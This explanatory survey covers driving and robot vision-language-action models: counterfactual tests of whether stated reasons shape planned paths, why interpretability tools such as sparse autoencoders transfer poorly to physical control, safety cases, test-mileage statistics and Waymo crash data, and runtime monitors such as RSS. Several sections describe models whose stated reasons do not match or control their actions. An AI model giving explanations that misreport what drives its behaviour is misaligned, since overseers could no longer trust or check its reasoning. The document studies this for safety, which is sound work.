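When NVIDIA rewarded its driving model only for the quality of its stated reasons, the reasons got better grades but matched the model's paths less often. A grader who read only the text would still have preferred this model.

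A high consistency score does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a passenger watches the road and says "slowing down for the pedestrian" each time the driver brakes. The comments match the driving, but the driver would brake even if the passenger were silent. Similarly, a VLA's stated reason and its path can agree because both depend on the same images, even if the reason has no effect on the path.

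The score also covers only the manoeuvre, not its cause. If the model brakes because of a lamp post but gives a pedestrian as the reason, it still scores 1. Rewarding consistency does not fix this, since the model can earn the reward by learning to predict its own path and describe it. A low score is more informative, because a reason that contradicts the path cannot describe it accurately.

### Editing the reason

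To test faithfulness, researchers can keep the images the same, change the reason and check whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving VLAs. They deleted the reason, rewrote its decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negated it or replaced it with a decision from another scene. Any change in wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

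$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $d_T$ is the average distance between the original path and the path after edit *T*. For scale, they also replaced the camera images with blanks. All figures are in metres.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
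| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to a missing reason than to a wrong one, so they apparently depend more on having some text in that position than on what it says. (ORION's figures come from a different dataset.) Alpamayo-1.5 reacted more to a wrong reason. Deleting its reason changed the path no more than a paraphrase did, but a wrong decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. It can evidently plan from the images alone, but a reason that contradicts them pulls it partly off course.

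Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and paths are only weakly coupled, because even the strongest change to a reason's content had less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is rather harsh. Blanking the cameras removes all the model's information about the road, while changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a car by perhaps a metre. There is also good reason for a planner not to follow an instruction to stop when the cameras show a clear road. It would be fairer to compare each change in path with the change that the new decision calls for.

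The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 had not received the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA describes, but Alpamayo-1.5 had. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more strongly to all three kinds of wrong decision, so this training may strengthen the link between the model's reason and its path.

The researchers also compared the stated direction with the side on which the unedited path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's reasons matched its paths best, but it was not the model that responded most to the content of its reasons, as one would expect if consistency and faithfulness are different properties. The Alpamayo result may be too pessimistic, because NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift after which the car returns to its lane, so the end of the path is a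 poor measure of the nudge's direction.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images an object that the model had given as a reason. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so they do respond to the scene, but the path did not always change when the reasons did. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the model gave a different vehicle as its reason for nudging left, but its path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

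In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link. In the one scene where they gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that called for contradictory behaviour, its path did not change at all, but the averages from Manalu and colleagues show that this does not hold in general. *CausalDriveBench* also tested 13 models on questions about causes in traffic scenes and found almost no correlation between correct answers and accurate paths (−0.1). This comparison between models does not show whether any one of them uses its own reasons.

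### When a better reason improves the action

Whereas the edits by Manalu and colleagues mostly made the reasons worse, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to improve them in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. They trained a separate model to estimate how likely a reason is to be correct once finished, while the VLA is still generating it. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software favours next words that raise it, without changing the VLA itself.

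With Alpamayo-1.5, the share of reasons that a language model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In one scene, the car was about to turn left on a yellow arrow because its reason referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When its reason mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell by 30.4%.

Some of that reduction may be due to chance. Karnik and colleagues chose the 300 drives because the unmodified model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, and another attempt at its worst drives would probably go better anyway. But their method did better than picking the best of four unmodified reasons, which had the same advantage of a new attempt, so the correction itself probably helped. Unlike most of the edits by Manalu and colleagues, the corrected reasons agree with the images, so a planner that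 weighs both the reasons and the images may be more likely to follow them.

The same method failed with DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that generates a reason before each action chunk. The accuracy of its statements about whether it had grasped an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate hardly changed. When a robot wrongly reported holding the cream cheese and the software corrected the report, the robot made nearly the same movements.

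Yet DeepThinkVLA does make some use of its reasons. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), the policy received an instruction that named the wrong object, together with the reason it had generated for the correct instruction. Adding this reason recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction. The policy apparently uses the reason to identify which object to handle but not to track whether it is holding that object, so some statements in a reason can be faithful while others are not.

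### The developers' case and the reply

NVIDIA argues that having a model state its reasons improves its driving, makes its decisions readable and allows safety checks while the car is moving. In difficult recorded scenes, a model trained to state reasons had a path error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for one trained only on paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model that stated reasons left the road in 11% of drives, compared with 17% for the other model. The difference in close encounters, 3% compared with 4%, was well within the margin of error.

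About half of the improvement in path error did not require reasons. A model that learned to name its manoeuvres but not their causes had an error of 0.928 metres. Critics mainly reply that training on reasons can improve a model's internal features without making its path depend on the reasons it states later. SimLingo drove about as well without its commentary, and deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reason had almost no effect on its path. Manalu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Planning could remain strong without it, and Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product.

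Developers could answer that a stated reason is useful even if it does not control the path. If the model's stated reason is that it is stopping for a pedestrian, but the planned path does not slow the car, software could raise an alarm before the car follows that path. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists commentary among the functions of SimLingo that a hazard analysis should cover, although that does not make the commentary evidence of safety.

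The alarm would work only if contradictions were rare in normal driving. With the direction test by Manalu and colleagues, it would go off in 84 of Alpamayo-1.5's 155 scenes. It would also stay silent in a more dangerous case, where the model fails to detect the pedestrian, outputs a clear road as its reason and drives on.

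## Which assumptions of language-model interpretability fail in physical control

Researchers can study a driving model's stated reason much as they study a language model's output, because both are text. The path the car follows, however, is a list of numbers. Researchers can apply probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to any network's activations, but when they use these methods on language models, they rely on assumptions that usually hold for text and often fail for movement.

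### Internal states can be read out as words

A language model's last step multiplies its activations by a matrix to give every word in the vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer's activations (the "logit lens") to see which words score highest there. They can also collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask another language model to name the feature.

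Jin and colleagues point out that the logit lens does not carry over to movements, because commands to an arm are not words in the model's vocabulary. OpenVLA does output movements as tokens, but each token stands for one of 256 numerical values. Collected examples are also harder to interpret, since most people could not say what ten lidar point clouds or ten one-second arm movements have in common, as they could with ten sentences about bridges.

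Words can still label some neurons and features in the vision-language part of a policy. Grant and colleagues matched the neurons of π0.5 to words and found that the share linked to motion verbs, such as "pick" and "push", rose from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes a feature in π0.5 that responds both to containers in the camera images and to words for containers in the instruction, so the words help to name the visual feature. But a neuron linked to "push" does not necessarily make the robot push, and clamping colour neurons did not reliably steer a real arm.

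For movements, researchers have replaced words with events, such as a grasp, or with a fixed list of statements about the scene. Jin and colleagues identify events from the hand's path alone, so their method misses a cup slipping from the gripper if the hand continues along the same path.

### Small reconstruction errors are harmless

If an SAE's error makes a language model write "large" instead of "big", the sentence keeps its meaning. Larger errors make a language model's predictions worse, but even small errors can make a robot fail completely.

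When Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, no rollout succeeded at any layer except the last, although the SAEs reproduced 87 to 96% of the variance. Jin and colleagues trained their own SAEs and measured a success rate of at most 0.2% at layers 0, 16 and 24. The rate was 34.8% at layer 31, the last, compared with 68.0% without an SAE.

Both groups blame the way OpenVLA outputs movements. It generates seven tokens one after another, each time choosing the highest-scoring of 256 values. A small error can change which value scores highest, and a changed token can alter the later ones that depend on it. If each token has a 95% chance of staying the same, all seven stay the same in only about 70% of time steps (0.95⁷). Jin and colleagues found that failed rollouts typically ended with movements close to zero. The camera image then stops changing, so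 the policy keeps producing the same output and the robot stays stuck.

Policies with continuous outputs lose less performance with an SAE. π0.5 succeeded in at least 95% of rollouts at every layer that Jin and colleagues tested. Grant and colleagues report 99.2% success for OpenVLA-OFT with an SAE and conclude that the form of the output determines whether SAEs work. However, OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in its training and in planning eight steps at once. Averaged over all 32 layers, its success rate with an SAE was 80.1%, compared with 95.4% without one, so continuous outputs did not fully prevent the loss.

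One remedy is to train the SAE to avoid the errors that affect the movement most. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* measures a reconstruction error *e* by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e\cdot g_n)^2$$

where $g_n$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's movement in example *n*. An error in a direction that does not affect the movement costs nothing. Training with this measure reproduced less of the variance but preserved the probabilities of the recorded movements better.

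### Averaging over tokens is safe

The topic of a paragraph usually stays the same from word to word, so averaging activations over its tokens preserves the topic. The action expert in π0.5 has 50 positions, one for each command in a chunk. If the hand approaches a cup in the first 20 and the gripper closes at the 21st, averaging over all 50 loses the timing of the grasp.

Grant and colleagues compared two types of SAE. One processes each token separately, and the other processes the average of the tokens and writes the result to every position. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over layers.

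| Policy | No SAE | SAE per token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |

In π0.5, averaging the activations almost eliminated task success, even though the SAE reproduced over 95% of the variance. The SAE learns to reproduce the average, so this score may be a poor measure of what the averaging removed.

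The way the result goes back into the policy also matters. Replacement uses the reconstruction in place of the original activations. Residual write-back, which Jin and colleagues use for their single-feature edits, keeps the original activations and adds only the change caused by the edit.

With residual write-back, success with the averaging SAE rose from 0.0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% in GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. Much of the collapse therefore came from discarding the information that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, although each comparison covers a single setting and there is none for π0.5. The recovery does not show that the averaging SAE captured the timing of the grasp, because residual write-back keeps the original activations, which contain that timing.

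The apparent exceptions in the table are also less certain than they look. The paper states that all the figures for X-VLA and GR00T come from replacement, but that makes their averages of 80.4% and 82.6% hard to reconcile with the 3.3% and 2.0% in the single settings. Its introduction, however, says that these two policies tolerate averaging only with residual write-back. In SmolVLA, the SAE replaced only what one part of each layer adds to the activations, leaving the rest unchanged, which could explain why averaging made no difference.

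Averaging activations in the last four layers of π0.5's vision-language part left success at 60 to 85%, but the model almost never tolerated averaging in earlier layers. Grant and colleagues suggest this is because late activations vary little between positions. Jin and colleagues explain that a change in a late layer reaches few layers of the action expert, which is another possible reason.

Language researchers normally train SAEs on separate tokens, so this failure concerns a shortcut in some robot studies more than SAEs themselves.

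### The samples are varied

An SAE for a language model can learn from millions of unrelated documents. A car that waits at a red light for one minute and records 10 frames per second adds 600 nearly identical images. Motzkus and Bernhard note that the driving data in NAVSIM contain several moments from the same scenario and show the same places on different dates. An SAE trained on such repetitive data can reduce its error by devoting a feature to one junction. Language models also memorise passages that occur often in their training data, but driving and robot recordings contain far more repetition.

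Grant and colleagues measured how much the set of active features overlaps between successive time steps. Of the features active in at least one of two successive steps, 61 to 71% were active in both, compared with 12 to 18% for random pairs of steps.

A temporal SAE, a method designed for language, learns to give neighbouring tokens similar features. In robot policies, neighbouring steps were already so similar that this training made their features almost identical, raising their cosine similarity from 0.86 to 0.997. Success rates were lower than with an ordinary per-token SAE in all five policies, falling from 67.2% to 35.1% in SmolVLA, for example. Grant and colleagues used the published strength for the training term that encourages similarity, so a weaker setting might work better.

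An SAE trained on one robot may also fail on another. At layer 0, an SAE trained on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO reproduced 99% of their variance, but only 34% when X-VLA controlled a different arm. By the middle layers, reconstructions for that arm were no better than always outputting the average activation.

To discourage memorisation, Motzkus and Bernhard gave each SAE a score:

$$S = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,R^2 - 0.2\max(0,\ a - a_{\text{random}})$$

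*F* measures how well a probe can recover the driving command from the features, and $R^2$ does the same for speed and acceleration. The score is reduced if a probe can identify the scenario with accuracy *a* above chance. The archetypal SAE scored 0.44, compared with 0.91 for the chosen SAE, and memorisation is the suspected cause. But the penalty for identifying the scenario cannot exceed 0.2, so more than half of the gap must come from features that carry less information about the command, speed and acceleration.

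Ahmed and colleagues check each feature for memorisation. A feature's name passes their test on new episodes only if the feature is active in several of them and no single episode accounts for too large a share of the cases. In OpenVLA, no name for an individual neuron or random direction passed.

### One forward pass is the unit of study

A researcher can explain one word from a language model by holding the earlier words fixed and studying the single pass that produced it. A movement often takes more than one pass. π0, for example, uses ten. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that diffusion policies need 10 to 100.

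π0.5 generates each chunk of actions in ten passes over 50 positions, so each layer of its action expert produces 500 activation vectors per chunk. A feature might matter in the first pass, when the input is pure noise, but not in the last. Jin and colleagues record which pass each activation comes from but average over the passes before ranking features, so their ranking could miss a feature that matters in only a few passes. *ACG* (2025) intervenes during the passes, steering the direction the policy computes away from the direction of a deliberately incoherent movement.

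Using several passes to turn noise into a movement also complicates activation patching, because any mismatch in the starting noise carries over into the movement. In two tests of π0.5 by Grant and colleagues, the resulting errors (2.18 and 3.73) were larger than the movement itself (1.03).

After the last pass, the movement changes what the cameras record next. Suppose an edited feature turns a car 0.5 degrees off course at 15 metres per second. If nothing corrects the error, the car travels 60 metres in four seconds and drifts sideways by

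$$60 \times \sin 0.5^\circ \approx 0.52 \text{ metres}$$

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of space on each side, so it stays in its lane if it drifts less than that. If an edit to the network adds another 0.5 degrees every second, the drift reaches about 1.05 metres and the car crosses the line. A test of only the first output would find a tiny error whether or not the car later left its lane. Feedback can help, because a planner that notices the drift in the next image can steer back.

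An early mistake can also affect what a language model does later, since each word it generates becomes input for the next. But a researcher can store the text and rerun the model from any word. For a robot, the researcher also has to restore the positions and speeds of everything around it, which usually requires a simulator. The study by Grant and colleagues took about 10,000 hours of computing on data-centre graphics cards.

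The timing of an intervention matters as well as its size. Switching off features in GR00T throughout a rollout lowered the success rate by 30.5 percentage points. Switching them off only in the early part lowered it by 29.7 points, compared with about 14 points for either the middle or the late part.

### A feature is a single direction

Many properties of text, such as how formal a sentence is, fit on one scale, but an angle does not, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction and yet lie at opposite ends. A feature that follows the cosine of the angle avoids this jump but has the same value for 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, so a network needs both the cosine and the sine to represent the angle fully.

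An SAE can still represent such quantities by using many features, each active in one small region, while a block feature represents the whole quantity together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports a block in π0.5 that varied with the hand's position in space, although the policy receives only joint angles. In another policy, one block represented both sides of the gripper and how far it was open, while the SAE used a separate feature for each side. Blocks of 16 numbers effectively used only about five dimensions, so bigger blocks are not always better.

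The study also tested blocks in closed loop. A robot was told to put one object in a basket, while edited features redirected it to another object. The robot chose the new object in all 60 trials with blocks and in 53 with SAE features, and it finished the task in 56 and 45 trials, respectively. The blocks contained about seven numbers on average and the SAE edits only 2.5, so the extra numbers may explain part of the blocks' advantage.

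These edits are also weaker evidence about geometry than they seem, because they changed which object the robot was looking for, such as an apple instead of a banana, and not a position or an angle. No one has yet reliably steered positions in closed loop. Language models also have multidimensional features, such as a circle for the days of the week, so this difficulty is not unique to robots.

### An active feature means that something is present

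In a language model, a feature for bridges is active when the text mentions a bridge, and researchers usually name it from the passages where it is most active. Motzkus and Bernhard found that this approach works badly for several outputs of the planner GTRS. Its traffic-light score is high when the planner detects no sign of a violation, so a street without a traffic light gets the highest score. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring examples might see such streets and learn nothing about how the planner recognises a red light.

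A related problem is that attribution can miss inputs that matter. Suppose the grade comes from a sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At a grade of 0.999, the sigmoid's slope is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. An attribution method that multiplies by this slope will score an input close to zero, even if changing that input would change the grade considerably.

Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring examples instead. For future planners, they suggest training these outputs to detect violations and inverting the score afterwards, so that a high activation again means the planner has detected something. They did not train such a planner. A text filter that outputs "safe" is ambiguous in the same way, because it may have recognised harmless content or failed to detect harmful content.

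### The reply that these are engineering limits

Some researchers argue that better tools will overcome these failures. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, attribute memorised features to averaging over tokens and naming features by hand. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* also criticises earlier sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for averaging or using too little data. Its own SAEs were trained on 45,344 episodes, with every token kept separate.

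The results from Grant and colleagues partly support this view. They applied SAEs to each token in two layers of π0.5's action expert. With 32 active features, the policy succeeded in 109 of 240 rollouts, compared with 210 without an SAE. With 128, it succeeded in 205, compared with 206 without one. When they averaged over tokens instead, the policy succeeded in only 10 of 240 rollouts, even with 128 active features.

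A better sparse autoencoder makes the initial error smaller, but feedback from the physical world may still make that error grow, and finding out whether it does requires running the robot or a simulator. Allowing more active features can reduce the initial error, but 128 active features are harder for a person to examine than 32.

The methods that transfer best change the goal in the vision-language part. When Grant and colleagues restored the goal while the instruction contained only filler words, GR00T completed the chosen task in 93 of 100 rollouts, compared with 91 of 100 with the true instruction. In π0.5, a direction built from 32 SAE features worked in 64 of 150 rollouts, nearly as often as the original direction at the same layer (74 of 150).

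The results still depend on the model. Adding one direction at every word of the instruction worked in π0.5 but never in SmolVLA, which needed a separate change for each word. In GR00T, the edit worked almost as well after a per-token SAE (88 of 100) but hardly at all after an averaging SAE (10 of 100). In OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part, the edit succeeded in 8 of 30 rollouts, barely more than the 6 of 30 with filler words alone.

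## Safety cases, test mileage and independent monitors

Companies already carry passengers in driverless cars whose networks nobody can fully explain. They justify this mainly with a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Philip Koopman is an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the robotaxi industry.

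### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe three basic parts of a safety case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A safety case also needs a context, which is the set of conditions under which the claims are supposed to hold.

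Developers can easily collect evidence that supports what they already believe. The Assurance 2.0 framework therefore adds defeaters, which are objections that would undermine a claim or argument if true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

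Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi stops in time for any pedestrian who comes into view at least 20 metres ahead. The context is dry city streets, by day and night, at up to 40 km/h. The company divides the claim into four smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian within 0.5 seconds | Recordings that the network was not trained on | Few of them show people pushing bicycles |
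| The planner orders full braking within another 0.2 seconds | Closed-loop simulation | It may react to the zebra crossing and not to the person |
| The brakes slow the car by 7 m/s² | Tests on a track | Tyres wear down between inspections |
| The car stops driving if it leaves the context | Tests with simulated rain and snow | Light rain may turn heavy too gradually |

Simple arithmetic connects these claims. At 40 km/h the car covers 7.8 metres in 0.7 seconds and another 8.8 metres while braking, a total of 16.6 metres. The claim therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. The company can accept that risk or add a claim that the car slows down beside parked vans.

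To answer the first objection, the company might stage 300 trials with people pushing bicycles. If the car detects all of them, the company can state with 95% confidence that the car misses fewer than 1 in 100, because a car that missed 1 in 100 would have only a 4.9% chance of passing every trial (0.99³⁰⁰). This is still a weak result for a fleet that passes thousands of pedestrians a day. The Uber crash in Tempe also showed that detection alone is not enough.

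The operating context is often the weakest part of a safety case for road vehicles. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the usual definition of a safety case still works, since it assumes a given environment while real streets keep producing unexpected obstacles and new types of vehicle. A complete case must also include a claim about who or what takes over when the car leaves the stated environment.

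### A safety case for SimLingo

Yu and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo, the camera-only driving VLA that follows natural-language instructions. They focused on a hazard that older driving software does not have, which is that the car might obey a passenger's instruction to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

They began with a standard hazard analysis, listing five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. They worked out what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless.

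This analysis led to two reusable patterns, which are templates for part of an argument. The Reject Instruction pattern supports the claim that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern supports the claim that it follows safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, because the same instruction can be harmless on an empty road and deadly at a junction.

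The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Nothing in the case applies to a real street. Part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is also specific to the simulator, where a car that refuses them collects penalty points.

The procedure is less thorough about evidence than about structure. In its last steps, the analyst searches the system's documents for support for each of the lowest claims, which makes confirmation easy to find. Yu and colleagues encourage analysts to repair gaps in the patterns, but the procedure has no step for seeking out defeaters. They leave explainability, ambiguous instructions and contradictory sensor data to future work. The case therefore contains no answer to the objection that the reasons SimLingo gives may have no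 effect on its path.

### Judging the car by its record

Some people in the industry think demands for explanations are misplaced. The essay *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* presents the movement towards explainable AI as a classic example of old thinking about car safety. On this view, a licensing office should judge a network by how it drives, just as it tests human drivers without asking how their brains recognise a cyclist.

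The difficulty is the amount of driving this takes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated it for deaths. If the chance of a fatal crash is *F* in every mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, *n* has to be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

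$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

The calculation is the same as for the 300 staged trials. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so cars that were just as dangerous would be unlikely to drive that far without causing one. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

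A test with no deaths is the most favourable case. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A study with an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the zero-failure bound for them is only 3.9 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the RAND figure. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The table gives crashes per million miles.

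| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo counted 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, a reduction of about 92%. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own staff. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, also found 92% fewer such crashes. The mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

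Outside researchers have reached similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

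Deaths are a different matter, because the 275 million miles assume that there are none. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, notes that Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles, although they were not directly responsible for either. In August 2026, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), a man in Dallas died after another car knocked him into a Waymo. Each death that counts against the fleet raises the bound:

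| Deaths counted | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Sources disagree on how many deaths to count. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes the first two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and a different car then killed the motorcyclist. Koopman divides each death by the number of vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths. The human death rate also varies by source. With The Argument's rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the bound for zero deaths falls to 238 million miles.

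The Argument replies to Zipper that deaths are the wrong statistic for now, and that far lower rates of injuries and airbag deployments are enough to show that Waymo's cars are safer. This is convincing for injuries, especially since the IIHS independently reached almost the same figure. Extending it to deaths requires assuming that a network's mistakes produce the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human mistakes do. Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that around 2 billion miles are needed.

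### What a new software release does to the count

The formula treats every mile as a test of the same system, but robotaxi companies update their software often, and retraining can change every weight in a network. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the next version could turn out to be a "death machine". Under that rule, Waymo might never reach 275 million miles between major updates.

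Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, noting that researchers did the same when they evaluated automatic emergency braking and that smaller samples would make the results less certain. This is a reasonable way to measure what the service has done for road safety so far, but it doesn't show that the next release is safe. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (2023), acknowledges that only methods that predict performance are available before an update.

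Crash data can still expose a very bad release quickly, though only after it has carried passengers. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would have about 19 crashes with injuries at the human rate, and between three and four at Waymo's average rate. A release as bad as an average human driver would stand out within a week. A release twice as bad as the previous one would be harder to detect, because it would have about seven such crashes a week, and roughly 1 in 18 ordinary weeks would have at least that many by chance.

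A fault limited to one situation may hardly affect the averages. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested a faulty update could have been the cause. Waymo did not directly address her suggestion, but told Zipper that every major update goes through rigorous testing.

Waymo says it compares each candidate release's results on a range of tests with fixed acceptance criteria. Some of its research simulates real crashes with its software in place of one of the drivers. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests can be run before a release, but their results depend on how well the simulator reproduces what the sensors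 would have measured.

### Monitors that can override the planner

A company can also leave the planner unexplained and verify a simpler checker that sits between the planner and the vehicle's controls. The checker tests each path the planner proposes against fixed rules. If a path fails, a simple fallback takes over, such as braking in the lane. The safety case then needs claims about the checker and the fallback, but far fewer about the planner.

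The best-known rules for cars are responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which the company Mobileye published in 2017. They define, for example, the smallest safe distance behind another car:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. With both cars at 15 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and minimum and maximum braking of 4 and 8 m/s², the distance is 25.7 metres. If the planner proposes to follow at 20 metres, the checker brakes. Another rule requires caution where visibility is limited, which covers the pedestrian behind the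 parked van.

Engineers can read this formula and test its implementation far more thoroughly than they could test a network with billions of weights. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, and on ice the rear car may not be able to brake at 4 m/s². More cautious values would cover ice, but they would make the car brake unnecessarily on dry roads, and the vehicle behind might then hit it.

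Robot arms have had independent monitors for decades. A separate safety controller measures the speed of each joint and the force on it, and cuts the power if either exceeds a limit, regardless of the policy's output. A laser scanner can also stop the arm when anything enters the area around it. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, the scanner has to detect the person while they are still at least 0.64 metres outside the arm's reach. The scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from objects, because stopping for a trolley does no harm. A car can't brake hard for every plastic bag, so its monitor needs more information about what is in front of it. Speed and force limits also don't prevent some hazards, such as a robot slowly pouring boiling water over someone's hand.

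### When the monitor shares the planner's perception

A checker for a car needs the positions and speeds of other road users, which usually come from a neural network. If the checker uses the same learned perception as the planner, a pedestrian the network misses will be absent from the input to both.

Suppose the perception network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the planner fails to brake for 1 in 1,000 of those the network detects. Without a checker, the car fails to brake for about 11 pedestrians in 10,000. A checker that catches 99% of the planner's mistakes reduces this to about 1.1 in 10,000, and over 90% of the remaining failures come from perception. A checker that caught all of the planner's mistakes would still leave 1 failure in 10,000, from perception.

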